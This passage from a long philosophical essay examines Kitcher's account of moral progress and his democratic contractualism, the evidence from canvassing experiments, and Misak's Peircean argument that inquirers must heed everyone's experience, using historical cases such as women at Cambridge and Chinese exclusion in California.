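Srinivasan asks what Kitcher could say to someone who proposed to ease social tension through fascism or genocide. Kitcher argues that a defender of privilege could not offer a coherent way of continuing the ethical project, because that would require a method for deciding whose wishes count, which is very hard to find. Srinivasan replies that obeying the leader is a coherent method. She adds that Kitcher's own method, discussion among equals, can go wrong when people are afraid or have learned to accept their position.

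Kitcher can show that an oppressive society does badly by his standard, but not that the oppressors are failing at anything they are trying to do. Anderson's criterion had the same limit when applied to a white supremacist who did not care what Black voters thought. The two accounts also support each other here. Kitcher admits that progress has depended a good deal on luck in how power was distributed, as when excluded people's voices "became too loud to ignore". Strikes and boycotts can make those voices louder by giving people back some of the power to refuse that, in Kitcher's story, every adult once had.

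This does not help people who have nothing to withhold. Human rights are meant to belong to people whether or not they can help or threaten anyone, and Buchanan recalls that the Nazis called some of their victims "useless eaters". He doubts that a theory that begins with people who need one another can explain the idea of human rights. Kitcher wants moral discussion to include all human beings, even those not yet born, and he argues that people today affect far more strangers than their ancestors did. That gives a considerate person reason to widen her concern, but an inconsiderate person could agree about the facts and still do nothing.

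### When the functions conflict

Even people who accept the functions Kitcher assigns to ethics may be unable to serve all of them at once. Ethics began by securing basic goods for everyone in the band, and later enabled people to develop their talents. A poor country may have to choose between one excellent university and a primary school in every village. Engineers face a similar choice when a faster road is also more dangerous.

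Kitcher considers and rejects two simple rules for such cases. The first counts a change as progress only if no function suffers, which would exclude many reforms that most people approve of. The second counts a change as progress if any function improves, whatever happens to the rest, which would let in nearly anything. He proposes instead to give renewed weight to the original function. His ideal is that everyone should have a serious and equal opportunity for a worthwhile life, meaning one in which people choose their own projects, have some success in them, and enjoy good relationships. This ideal would favour the village schools, though not if the country then had nobody to train the teachers.

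Kitcher defends the ideal partly by arguing that it coheres with his method, since he thinks people who discussed the matter as equals would probably accept it. O'Connor and colleagues answer that many harsh moral codes are coherent too. Kitcher replies that he uses coherence only to decide how people already engaged in ethics should continue, and not to justify ethics from nothing. But these people disagree about how to continue, and someone who cares most about great achievements may also have a coherent view.

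Adams (2012), in *Genealogies of Ethics*, calls the idea of ethics as a social technology Kitcher's most useful contribution, but argues that the function of ethics has since changed. He thinks the hardest moral question may be what, if anything, that function has become. He also asks why Kitcher denies that there are moral experts if ethics is a technology. Kitcher accepts that experts can find out which means work best when the functions of ethics do not conflict. When they do, a philosopher can only propose how much weight to give each function, and it is up to everyone to decide through the kind of conversation Kitcher describes in his later work.

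The comparison with tools is less helpful here. An engineer can measure how much time a faster road saves and estimate how many people will die on it, but she cannot work out from these figures how many deaths the time is worth. Kitcher accepts that some conflicts may never have a single answer. Two societies could then weigh the functions differently and each keep making progress forever without agreeing.

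## Inclusive conversation as the standard for moral claims

When the functions of ethics conflict, Kitcher leaves the decision to a conversation among the people it affects. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he develops this idea into a method he calls democratic contractualism. The book contains lectures he gave in Munich in 2019, with comments by Srinivasan and two other philosophers, Susan Neiman and Rahel Jaeggi. His examples of moral progress are the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. He thinks all three could have come sooner, and in a summary of the method he says he wants future progress to be "less chancy and less bloody".

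### How the method works

The method has to overcome both exclusion and false consciousness. In exclusion, people complain and nobody listens. False consciousness arises when a society reserves certain ideals, such as being a scholar, for one group. Some members of another group could live by those ideals and would be better off if they did, but at least some of them accept that such a life is not for them. In the extreme case everyone accepts this, so nobody complains.

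Kitcher's remedy is a conversation that meets three conditions. It includes the perspectives of everyone affected, though representatives may speak for them. The participants rely on the best information available, which rules out proposals based on false claims. They are also mutually engaged, meaning that they treat one another as equals and respond to one another's needs and feelings. Kellogg (2022), in a review titled *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the eleven principles of the method, which in plainer words are:

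1. A situation is provisionally a moral problem if some person or group resents the fact that accepted morality permits it.
2. If the problem is also urgent, people should start a moral inquiry.
3. A proper inquiry is an ideal conversation suited to the situation.
4. When people bring a complaint to a group, it is urgent if an inclusive and well-informed discussion within that group, starting from sympathy with the complainants, would rank it among the most urgent.
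5. The group is justified in its choice of inquiries if it takes up only urgent complaints, and does not pass over one that everyone in that discussion would rank above one it took up.
6. People are justified in calling the situation a problem if the inquiry would confirm that it is one.
7. An ideal conversation is one that meets the three conditions.
8. A solution is justified if such a conversation, representing those with a stake in the old situation or the new one, would endorse the change.
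9. A change is progress if people would keep it through an endless series of further justified solutions.
10. Even without complaints, a society should periodically check whether it is justified in restricting the ideals open to some groups, beginning where a mistake would cause the most suffering.
11. If someone uses such a restriction to argue that the complainants deserve no sympathy, people should examine the restriction separately.

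A complaint can be justified even if no real meeting endorses it, because the test is what people would conclude under the three conditions. This protects complainants from a hostile committee, but somebody still has to judge what the ideal conversation would conclude. The principle on urgency also relies heavily on the people complained about. Kitcher requires them to start from sympathy, which people accused of a wrong often find especially hard.

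### Women at Cambridge

The dispute over women at the University of Cambridge illustrates what the method would require of people. The first women's college there opened in 1869 with five students. Women were soon taking the university's examinations, and in 1890 Philippa Fawcett scored higher in mathematics than the top-ranked man. The university still refused to give women degrees. In 1897 its graduates, all men, voted by more than two to one against a modest proposal to change this, and women did not receive full degrees until 1948.

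The women who had passed the examinations complained, so their problem was exclusion. They had no part in the vote of 1897, so by Kitcher's standard it did not settle whether their complaint was justified. The information condition would have ruled out one popular argument against them. In 1873 Edward Clarke, a Boston doctor, claimed that serious study damaged women's health. Eleanor Sidgwick, who later ran one of the Cambridge women's colleges, surveyed women who had studied at Cambridge and Oxford and compared them with their sisters. She reported in 1890 that the students were at least as healthy.

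Many other women had never thought of going to university and did not complain. Kitcher's tenth principle is meant for them. A reviewer would ask what they would be missing if the belief that scholarship was unsuitable for women turned out to be false. To test such a belief, Kitcher relies mainly on the kind of social experiment that John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor proposed, as Testini (2024) explains in *Kitcher, Philip, Moral Progress*. A society opens an occupation to women and sees who takes it up and how they fare, so nobody has to decide in advance what women really want. The Cambridge colleges were a small experiment of this kind, although they mostly reached families who could pay.

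Experiments also help guard against the danger that reformers will dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as a victim of false consciousness. In 1889 more than a hundred women signed a public appeal against giving women the vote in parliamentary elections. The novelist Mary Ward, who helped organise it, had also helped found a women's college at Oxford, so she had plainly not accepted everything her society told her about women. She may have been wrong about the vote, but attributing her view to false consciousness would have avoided answering her arguments. The conversation Kitcher describes would have included her, along with women who were content at home and feared that others would think less of their work. These women's concerns are a good reason not to push women into universities, but they don't justify keeping other women out.

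### Does agreement show that a solution is right, or make it right?

Suppose a conversation that meets all three conditions endorses awarding degrees to women. The agreement might be evidence that awarding them is right, as agreement among careful doctors is evidence that a patient has a disease. Whether she has the disease doesn't depend on what the doctors think. Or the agreement might be what makes awarding the degrees right, as winning the most votes makes someone the mayor.

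In *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, Benedict Lane explains the difference using Rawls's distinction about justice. If the person who cuts a cake has to take the last piece, the procedure reliably produces equal shares. A criminal trial aims to convict only the guilty, but sometimes fails. In both cases people have a standard for the result that doesn't depend on the procedure. A series of fair bets has no such standard, and whatever distribution of money results is fair because the bets were. Lane calls the corresponding view of morality pure proceduralism. He thinks Kitcher holds it, because Kitcher says justification "emerges from the process of moral inquiry" and progress happens when justification lasts.

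Extreme false consciousness is a problem for Kitcher's view. Suppose that in a village in 1850, neither men nor women have ever thought that a woman might study. Kitcher would say that the villagers should review the restriction. But Lane argues that if only the procedure makes things right or wrong, there is nothing yet for them to find by reviewing it. Kitcher cannot object that the villagers have missed a moral truth, because he denies that there are moral truths independent of inquiry. He also cannot just say that they learned their opinion from a patriarchal upbringing, since an opinion with a bad origin might still survive a good conversation. So Kitcher has to either give up the duty to review or admit a standard outside the procedure. Lane would give up the duty, because he thinks people almost always learn that something is morally wrong from somebody telling them.

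Kitcher has a better answer than this suggests, because his principles concern what people *would* agree to. There may already be a fact about what the villagers would conclude if they knew how women elsewhere lived, even though nobody there has complained. A review could then discover that conclusion, just as a doctor can find disease in people who feel well. But what a village woman would say after learning about other lives may depend on who tells her about them and in what order, in which case there is no single conclusion to find.

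Lane also asks why the procedure matters morally. If its purpose is to spare people the unpleasantness of living with others who ignore them, they have a practical reason to take part. But people who try to become morally better usually think they are doing more than avoiding unpleasantness. Lane suggests that pragmatists might treat morality as a joint project that creates its own facts, just as shared practices turn paper into money or two people into a married couple. This would explain how moral facts can depend on us and still be facts. But slaveholders' shared practices also made some people legal property, so pragmatists would need a way to tell which joint projects create moral facts.

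Testini argues that the conditions for the conversation already contain a moral judgment. Requiring respect for every participant seems to presuppose that everyone has an equal right to take part, and the conversation cannot establish that right if it has to assume it to begin. Kitcher replies that people learned the conditions from past progress and may revise them. He writes that someone who studies the history and decides to "focus only on the heroes" will see something like the ideal conversation emerge. But that person has to decide who the heroes were, and a defender of the Confederacy would choose different ones.

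These objections mostly concern the claim that agreement makes a solution right. It is more plausible to treat agreement only as evidence. People can then review a restriction before anyone complains, and a group can follow the method and still be wrong, as the firm with the night rota was. But Kitcher must then say what the agreement is evidence of, and his theory of ethics as a social technology gives only part of an answer.

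Other philosophers have proposed similar tests. The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the foreseeable results of everyone following it. He derives the rules of discussion from what people already presuppose when they argue seriously. For example, someone who tries to convince others by giving reasons cannot consistently silence people who have reasons to give. Kitcher expects people's idea of a good conversation to keep changing, and he requires sympathy as well as argument.

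Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit an act. He chose "reject" rather than "accept" because a self-sacrificing person might accept a heavy burden that she could reasonably refuse. This helps with the village of 1850, since the women could reasonably reject the restriction even if none of them did. A person can also apply the test alone. But that person has to decide what is reasonable, and a husband in 1850 might have been sure that his wife had no reasonable objection. Kitcher would want him to ask her, and to find out what she would say if she had other choices.

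### Did conversation bring about the progress?

Srinivasan, one of the three commentators, called her contribution *The Limits of Conversation*. Kellogg quotes one of the three as saying that much moral progress has been "a history of power", in which the dominant used power against the oppressed until the oppressed took some of it for themselves. The American campaign for women's suffrage fits this description better than that of a conversation. In 1872 an official in St Louis refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter. She took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine men decided that she was a citizen but that citizenship did not give her the right to vote. Women won that right nationally only in 1920, after decades of marches, pickets and arrests.

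Kitcher accepts that nobody invited the suffragists to a conversation, and counts this as a mistake that people could have corrected. He offers a method for making progress, and the fact that earlier generations lacked it doesn't show that it would fail. Similarly, a doctor can be right to recommend vaccination even though many people survived smallpox without it. But a doctor can vaccinate a patient who has no power, whereas Kitcher's method needs the cooperation of people who have power and may want to keep it. The stronger version of the objection is therefore that future conversations may never start unless contention, or something like it, gives the powerful a reason to talk.

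But power can't be the whole explanation of progress. Neiman, who contributed *Progress, Regress, and Power*, insists in her later book that justice is sharply distinct from power and that moral progress is possible, according to APA Blog's *Left Is Not Woke* (2023). If the suffragists' victory had been only a shift of power, it would have been no more progressive than the overthrow of Reconstruction.

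Reversals of moral change pose a different problem. After the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, they kept girls out of secondary school, and the next year they banned women from universities. Kitcher can still say that opening these schools and universities to them was progress, because he asks whether a change would survive further *justified* solutions, and the bans were not justified, since women were excluded from the decision. But this also means that no number of years under a new norm can prove that adopting it was progress, since people in a better conversation might one day reject it.

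Jaeggi, a social philosopher, shares Kitcher's view that progress moves away from problems rather than towards a goal, but she thinks crises drive it. Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, describes forms of life as changing in response to second-order problems, which arise when a society's usual ways of solving its problems fail. Wartime labour may illustrate this. During the First World War, large numbers of American women took over men's jobs, which made it harder to argue that they were too fragile for public life. The war, rather than any conversation, had opened those jobs to them. Kitcher can accept this and point out that a crisis does not determine what people learn from it. After the Second World War, many employers dismissed women to make room for returning soldiers. Jaeggi agrees that societies can respond badly. She would call a response regressive when it blocks learning, but critics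 reply that she cannot tell learning from regression without relying on liberal values.

Kellogg thinks the choice between conversation and power leaves out how people's preferences change. Preferences rest on habits. Talk alone seldom changes habits, but long conflicts sometimes do, partly by changing what the dispute is about. His example is assisted dying. Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor, built a device with which patients could end their own lives, and a jury convicted him of murder in 1999 after he gave a fatal injection himself. Kellogg says that before Kevorkian's trials, people argued about whether such deaths were suicide or homicide, and that later they could discuss which patients should qualify and what safeguards doctors should follow. The example supports his general point, but he overstates the effect of Kevorkian's prison sentence, because Oregon's voters had approved an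 assisted-dying law with detailed safeguards in 1994, five years before the conviction.

### When a complaint sounds like an insult

People may refuse to listen even when nobody's power is directly at stake. In *Can We Talk?*, Anderson explains this by distinguishing two kinds of moral claim. A first-order claim calls for action, such as ending discrimination in housing. A second-order claim judges people's characters. She argues that much political hostility comes from hearing first-order claims as second-order ones. For example, a woman says that landlords are turning Black tenants away, and her neighbour takes her to mean that he is a bad person. He then defends himself, and they stop discussing the discrimination.

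Her example is a meeting in Marathon County, Wisconsin, in 2021. Black and Hmong residents, a small minority there, wanted the county board to declare the county "a community for all". Some had been unable to rent a flat until a white person vouched for them. White opponents said they had never heard of any discrimination and that raising the subject was divisive. One said people who worked hard all day were sick of hearing that they were racists. The opponents responded to the residents' evidence about housing as if it were an accusation about their own characters.

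The meeting arguably met Kitcher's first condition, since people from both sides could speak, but it failed the other two. These failures were connected, because the opponents distrusted the complainants and so dismissed their information. For the same reason, Anderson doubts that facts alone will calm people who are afraid or resentful. She also criticises complainants and their allies who express contempt. The ten-thousandth person to denounce a stranger's racist joke online spreads the joke further and teaches others to stay silent.

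Anderson admires Ayaz Virji, a Muslim doctor in the small town of Dawson, Minnesota, whose neighbours became hostile around the 2016 election. At a Lutheran pastor's invitation, he gave talks about his faith, showed pictures of his family and their cat, and told his audience how the hostility had hurt him. Many people applauded, and one apologised. She grants that it would be unjust to expect every member of a despised group to do this. The same reservation applies to Kitcher, because if mutual engagement requires both sides to be sympathetic, people who have been wronged may have to comfort those who wronged them before anyone discusses the wrong.

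### Testing mutual engagement on the doorstep

The American political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have tested whether sympathetic conversation changes minds. In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study reporting that a single talk with a gay canvasser lastingly increased people's support for same-sex marriage. When Broockman and Kalla tried to build on the study, they and a colleague found signs that its data were not genuine, and they helped to bring about its retraction in 2015.

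They published their own experiment in 2016. In Miami, 56 canvassers visited voters, who were randomly assigned to talk about either discrimination against transgender people or, for comparison, recycling. The conversation about discrimination took about ten minutes. Anderson explains that the canvassers asked voters for their opinions and listened without judging, rather than arguing for their own position. They invited voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The canvassers said that they or a friend were transgender and described similar experiences. Then they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

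The experiment included 501 voters. Those who had talked about discrimination rated transgender people about ten points higher on a hundred-point scale than the comparison group. That gap is larger than the rise in Americans' average rating of gay people between 1998 and 2012, and it lasted at least three months. The voters who had talked about discrimination also supported a law against it more strongly, even after seeing its opponents' arguments. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers had an effect.

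Broockman and Kalla's 2020 experiments were larger, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments, while others also exchanged stories with voters without judging them. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, but by only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group of a hundred past about three others. Two further experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, produced effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations. The method therefore worked again, but its effects were much smaller than in Miami.

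A later study by the same two researchers, published in 2023, compared the parts of these conversations. It found the most support for hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. Recalling one's own experience of being judged seemed to matter less. This counts against part of Anderson's explanation, which attributes much of the Florida result to that step. The finding about hearing others' experiences fits Kitcher's first condition rather well, because even a sympathetic person cannot supply a story she has never heard.

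The experiments test only part of what Kitcher means by mutual engagement. The canvassers listened politely, but they had come to change the voters' minds and did not intend to change their own. The same technique might work for a bad cause. The voters were also unusual, since fewer than 3% of the people the researchers first wrote to in Miami completed the opening survey. No one had to reach a joint decision or give anything up. An experiment by Erik Santoro and Broockman (2022) came closer to real disagreement by pairing Democrats with Republicans for video calls. Strangers who described their perfect day to each other felt much warmer towards the other party afterwards, though most of the gain faded within three months. Pairs who discussed why they disliked the other party felt no warmer. Kitcher's conversations would have to deal with the subjects on which people disagree.

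### What an unreachable ideal can do

No real conversation will ever include everyone a norm affects, give them all the best information and make them sympathetic to one another. According to Justice Everywhere, Kitcher nevertheless intends his method for real people, and he praised the French Citizens' Convention on Climate as a good start. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met over several months in 2019 and 2020, questioned experts and proposed ways to cut emissions fairly.

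His conditions help identify what such a meeting lacks. The members of the convention had good information and time to get to know one another, but nobody spoke as a member of a future generation or as a farmer in a country that French emissions might harm. The government and parliament then weakened or dropped many of the proposals, and in 2021 the members gave the government's response low marks. Comparing the convention with the ideal shows that the next one needs advocates for absent people and a firmer promise about what will happen to its conclusions. The ideal doesn't have to be described precisely for this purpose, as long as people can tell which of two arrangements comes closer to it.

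A person can also use the ideal on her own. Kitcher thinks it would be silly to call a meeting for every moral decision, and suggests that she try to follow the course the conversation would have taken. This is useful if it makes her notice whose views she does not know and ask those people. If she merely imagines their answers, she is doing what Condorcet did when he badly misjudged what freed people would do.

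Moving closer to the ideal in one respect can also make things worse when the other conditions are missing. Asking everyone to be sympathetic before all sides are included mainly benefits those already taking part, because it makes an angry complaint from outside look like the problem. At Cambridge in 1897, a more courteous debate would have done women little good when only men could vote afterward.

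## The argument that inquirers must heed everyone's experience

Kitcher wants the conversation to include everyone affected, but this requirement seems to assume the equality that some people deny. Misak tries to derive a duty to include people from a premise that even opponents of inclusion accept. In *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000), she argues that anyone who believes his moral opinions are true has already accepted a standard of evidence, and that he violates this standard when he refuses to listen to some group.

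### Peirce on how people settle their opinions

Misak takes this standard from Peirce. In *The Fixation of Belief* (November 1877), Peirce described doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape. He called this struggle inquiry, and thought it ended when people reached a settled belief. He compared four methods of settling belief and asked which could keep it settled.

People who use the method of tenacity keep their existing beliefs and avoid anything that might disturb them. Peirce thought this would fail because "the social impulse is against it". A tenacious man keeps meeting people who disagree with him, and in a saner moment it occurs to him that their opinions may be as good as his. Under the method of authority, a state or church teaches one doctrine and punishes dissent. Peirce thought this far superior to tenacity, but no institution can control opinion on every subject,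 and some people will notice that other countries believe other things. Those who use the a priori method adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason, and Peirce complained that this made opinion a matter of taste.

Only the method of science lets something outside people's opinions, an "external permanency", settle the question. Peirce added that it is the only one of the four methods that a person can follow wrongly. A scientist who throws out the readings she dislikes breaks the rules of her own method, whereas someone who clings to a foolish opinion is still following the method of tenacity correctly.

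In 1878 Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. Misak drops the claim that inquiry is fated to end in agreement, because it may never end, and keeps only the idea that a true belief would survive however far people inquired. Peirce seldom applied his theory of truth to ethics, and in lectures in 1898 he advised people to trust sentiment over reasoning in vital matters. Misak is therefore extending his theory to an area where he was often wary of applying it.

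### The argument in six steps

1. To believe something is to hold it true.
2. A true belief is one that would stand up to all evidence and argument.
3. So a believer is committed to letting the belief meet evidence and argument, and to revising it if it fails.
4. Moral beliefs answer to experience, including the experience of being wronged.
5. Anyone's experience might bear on a moral belief, and nobody can know in advance whose will.
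6. So a person who excludes others in advance discards possible evidence, which is a fault by his own standard.

The word "committed" in the third step describes what a believer is obliged to do, which may differ from what he does. Someone who borrows money is committed to repaying it even if he never does.

A case from California shows how the steps apply. In 1853 a white man named George Hall killed a Chinese miner, Ling Sing, and a jury convicted him largely on the word of Chinese witnesses. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction the next year. A statute barred Black and Native American people from testifying against white people, and Chief Justice Hugh Murray ruled that it covered the Chinese as well. He also called them naturally inferior and notorious liars.

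Murray offered these remarks as true, so he was committed to testing them against evidence. But his ruling made this harder, because a court cannot check whether witnesses are truthful if it never hears them. The ruling also kept out evidence about whether the ban was just. Chinese miners knew, as Murray did not, what it was like to live where a white man could rob them without fear of their testimony.

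### Why Misak thinks the argument reaches Carl Schmitt

Misak's chosen opponent is Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, and that a democracy needs a homogeneous people and may have to remove those who don't fit. Rawls addressed his political theory mainly to citizens already willing to live with others on fair terms, so it gives Schmitt little reason to change his mind. The American pragmatist Richard Rorty thought that nobody could justify liberal politics objectively. According to *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy*, Misak replies that without a notion of objective truth we have no argument against fascists like Schmitt, and she looks for a non-circular defence of democracy.

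Misak starts from what Schmitt himself did. He wrote books arguing that parliamentary government had failed and that liberals misunderstood politics. He evidently thought his conclusions true and his opponents' false. If so, he was committed to hearing evidence against his conclusions, and some of that evidence would come from the people he wanted to exclude. Misak does not have to persuade him first that these people are his equals.

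Schmitt could object to Peirce's account of truth because some truths seem to be beyond the reach of any inquiry, such as how many times Ling Sing sneezed on the morning he died. Misak answers that she is explaining what people commit themselves to when they call a belief true, not defining truth. The objection also matters less than it seems to, because the later steps of the argument need little more than the claim that evidence against a belief is a reason to doubt it. Someone who thinks truth has nothing to do with inquiry can still accept that claim.

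### Is the experience of being wronged evidence?

The fourth step is harder to defend. In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined someone who turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and immediately judges that what they are doing is wrong. He compared this person with a physicist who sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has passed. The proton helps explain why the physicist saw the trail. But Harman thought the person's upbringing was enough to explain their reaction to the cat, whether or not the children were doing wrong. Kitcher had a similar doubt about what could have caused Woolman's uneasiness.

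Misak follows Peirce in counting as experience whatever strikes people without their choosing it. She doesn't claim that people detect wrongness the way instruments detect protons. Peirce included the surprise of a mathematician who draws a diagram and finds a relation she did not expect, although numbers have no physical effect on her. Moral reactions can surprise people in the same way. A man who believes that animal pain doesn't matter may be horrified by the burning cat, and then he must give up the belief or explain the horror away.

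But racists don't choose their disgust either, and slaveholders felt wronged by abolition. Misak answers that an experience has to be weighed against other experiences and, like any evidence, can turn out to be misleading. If a man's disgust at sitting beside a Chinese passenger disappears once they have talked, that is a reason to distrust it. This answer makes the fourth step more plausible but also weaker, because careful people may weigh the same experiences differently. Misak accepts that some moral questions may have no single right answer.

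A more cautious version treats people who have been wronged as witnesses to what a norm does, and leaves open whether they are right to call the norm unjust. This version is hard to deny, but it lets Murray accept everything the miners say about their losses without changing his mind. Misak needs the stronger version, on which a miner who calls the ban unjust also gives Murray a reason he has to answer.

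### The bigot who has listened

Suppose a judge lets Chinese witnesses speak and then rejects everything they say as lies. He hasn't excluded anyone in advance, so he seems to meet the argument's requirement.

Misak can ask why he thinks they are lying. If he has checked their statements against the wounds and what white witnesses saw, and would reject a white man's evidence for the same faults, he has done nothing wrong, even if he is mistaken about this trial. If his only reason is that they are Chinese, he had still made up his mind before hearing them. If he treats even truthful answers as signs of cunning, nothing a witness could say would count against his belief, and he is using what Peirce called the method of tenacity.

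The argument requires more than letting people speak, because testimony that people give in fear is poor evidence. A better-informed judge could say that Chinese witnesses have good reason to lie because white miners might attack them for telling the truth. The judge could well be right, since people often hide things from those with power over them. That is a reason to discount some testimony, including testimony that all is well. But someone who wanted to know the truth would protect the witnesses and ask again.

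### The person who claims no truth for his views

Schmitt could avoid the argument by giving up the claim that his views are true. He could say that he is on one side of a fight, and that talk of justice is a weapon.

Misak would reply that he then has no moral belief for her to refute. He also gives up the right to say that his opponents are mistaken or that anyone ought to obey him. That is a lot for a political writer to give up, and few people with power have been willing to do so. Murray, for example, gave reasons for a ruling he could have enforced without them.

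But the argument can't stop someone who is willing to accept the consequences of rejecting it. A dictator can also publish reasons he doesn't believe. The argument gives other people grounds for criticising him, but Misak does not claim that it will make him listen. In milder and more common cases, people say that their moral views are only personal preferences, yet are indignant when somebody cheats them. Misak can fairly say that their conduct shows they believe more than they admit.

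### The cost of hearing everyone

Taken literally, the fifth step would prevent anyone from deciding anything. A legislature, for example, cannot hear every resident on every bill. Peirce himself argued, in his writing on the economy of research, that inquirers have limited money and time and must choose which ideas to test first.

The sensible reading is that inquirers may not rule anyone out in advance for being a certain kind of person, though they may hear a sample, or stop when new witnesses only repeat earlier ones. A school that forbids beating does not have to reopen the question whenever a parent praises caning, but it would have to if former pupils came forward with a new kind of evidence.

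Someone has to decide when inquirers have heard from enough people, and usually that is whoever already has power. Misak's argument obliges people to listen, but it doesn't oblige anyone to testify, which is a burden for the speakers. A woman who has described an assault to three officials, for example, may not want to describe it to a fourth.

### From inquiry to democracy

Robert Talisse, an American political philosopher, extends the argument to democracy. People who want their beliefs to be true have reason to live where they can find out if those beliefs are false. They need others to be free to publish, report and disagree, and they can't arrange this alone. In *Democracy and epistemology* (2015), a reply to Talisse, Annabelle Lever quotes his conclusion that "we have sufficient epistemological reasons to be democrats", meaning reasons that come from wanting to know the truth.

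Talisse wants these reasons to hold for people who have lost a vote on something they care deeply about. An opponent of abortion may think the law permits killing and be tempted to give up on democracy. Talisse would tell her that she still takes her view to be true, so she needs a society in which critics can challenge it and have to hear her answers.

In *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory* (2010), Talisse argues that Dewey's case for democracy fails and that pragmatists should build on Peirce. Dewey regarded democracy as a way of life that helps people grow. Talisse objects that reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good. Parents in a strict religious community may value obedience more than growth, and a state organised around Dewey's ideal would use their taxes and schools to promote something they reject. Talisse relies instead on norms of belief that he thinks everyone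 already accepts, whatever their view of Peirce.

*In Defense of Democracy as a Way of Life* (Ralston, 2008) replies that Dewey offered a procedure that makes room for pluralism, and illustrates it with a Canadian policy debate. One can also raise Talisse's objection against his own view. Some religious believers hold that no evidence should disturb their faith. Talisse can point out that they still call their faith true and often argue for it, but they may deny that this commits them to revising it. His starting point is narrower than Dewey's and probably acceptable to more people, but it is not completely neutral.

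### MacGilvray's doubts

The political theorist Eric MacGilvray opposes the view that, as he puts it, the relationship between belief, truth and inquiry "points in a decisively democratic direction" (quoted in Zaslow's doctoral thesis, McMaster University). In *Pragmatism and the Epistemic Defense of Democracy* (2007), he argues that doubt, not belief, is central to the pragmatist theory of inquiry, and that only people we consider reliable can make us doubt our beliefs. He concludes that any connection between pragmatism and democracy must be empirical and cannot follow from the concepts alone.

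This objection is strong because it comes from Peirce's own theory. Peirce insisted that inquiry begins with real doubt and that people should not pretend to doubt what they don't. Murray was sure that the Chinese lied. If a Chinese witness contradicted him, Murray would have become more confident of his opinion. On MacGilvray's account, he had no doubt to settle and so no reason to inquire.

MacGilvray returned to the subject in *Democratic Doubts* (2013), and Misak and Talisse replied in *Pragmatist Epistemology and Democratic Theory* (2014). Their theory has a good answer to the example of Murray. His opinion about who is reliable is itself a belief, so he is committed to testing it against evidence too. To find out whether Chinese witnesses lie more than others, someone has to listen to some of them and compare what they say with other evidence. Murray could have a reason to do this without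 feeling any doubt, just as a driver has a reason to check his brakes before he notices anything wrong.

MacGilvray's point is still strong in the case of someone who has checked. A person who has often found an astrologer's predictions false may stop listening to astrologers, and nothing in the concept of belief requires him to start again. People also have to find out by observation whether a whole society gains by listening to everyone or loses more through confusion and delay. Anderson could easily accept this, because her argument about power and bias was always empirical.

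### Being heard and having a share in the decision

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that inquirers must listen to Chinese miners. A doctor should listen to everything a patient says about her pain, but this doesn't give the patient a vote on the diagnosis. A ruler could likewise hear everyone and then decide alone. The East German secret police collected a lot of information about what citizens thought, but this gave citizens no more say in government. Misak would not call this heeding people, since the police were not open to learning that the regime was unjust. But a ruler who was open to learning this would meet her argument's demands and could still keep all his power.

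Someone is a decisive participant when her acceptance or refusal can change which norms are in force. Murray feared that if the Chinese could testify, they would gain this power too, and warned that Californians might soon see them "at the polls, in the jury box, upon the bench". California's ban on Chinese testimony had ended by 1873, but federal law prevented Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens until 1943. In California's 1879 vote on Chinese immigration, about 154,000 people voted against it and fewer than 900 in favour. Three years later, Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering the country.

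One argument for giving people more than a hearing is that officials listen better to people who can remove them, and that people speak more freely when they have some protection. This is plausible, but it is an empirical argument of the kind MacGilvray recommends. It is also a better argument for giving the vote to people the majority ignores than for trusting the majority, as the vote of 1879 shows.

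In a later paper, Misak adds that people who aim at truth must "sustain the conditions under which prevailing arrangements may be contested". This requires more than listening to objections. In the 1880s San Francisco required permits for laundries in wooden buildings, then refused about two hundred Chinese applicants while granting permits to almost everyone else. A Chinese laundryman had no vote, but he challenged this in court, and in 1886 the US Supreme Court overruled the city. Chinese residents still could not vote against the politicians who had barred their relatives from the country. Misak says only that her idea is "aligned with democratic politics", which seems about right.

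In *Democratic epistemology and democratic morality*, Lever and Chin distinguish an epistemic conception of democracy from an epistemic justification of it. A person can describe democracy as a way for citizens to inquire together without showing that it reaches better decisions than other forms of government. Lever and Chin doubt Misak and Talisse's strongest claims, but they do not favour rule by experts.

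*Why Democracy Cannot Be Grounded in Epistemic Principles* (2016) rejects the attempt to justify democracy without any moral values. The attempt begins with principles of belief that nobody can reasonably deny, derives duties that inquirers owe one another, and then derives democracy from those duties. The gap is clearest in the last step. People's experience of a norm varies greatly, so if votes were a reward for useful evidence, some people should have more votes than others. Giving everyone one vote requires the moral claim that people are entitled to an equal share of control over the rules they live under, which Schmitt rejects. Misak can therefore use her argument to challenge him to hear the people he excludes, but not to show him that they should help to govern.

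Who should be heard is also a separate question from who should decide. The exclusion law of 1882 affected families in southern China who had hoped to join relatives in California. By Misak's argument, American legislators should have listened to these families, but it is much less clear that the families should have had votes in an American election. Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a decision the boundary problem, and Matthew Festenstein considers what pragmatists can say about it in *The pragmatist demos and the boundary problem*. Evidence about a law can come from any country, but an election needs a list of voters, and the value of people's evidence does not determine who should be on it.

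## Who designs and judges large social experiments

Few voters have the time or training to judge most policies. The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought this made the usual picture of democracy untenable. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that modern governments deal with matters far outside ordinary citizens' experience, so public opinion is ill-informed and easy to manipulate. He compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row. He thought insiders have to govern, and the public can do little more than support one group of insiders against another.

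### Dewey's reply to Lippmann

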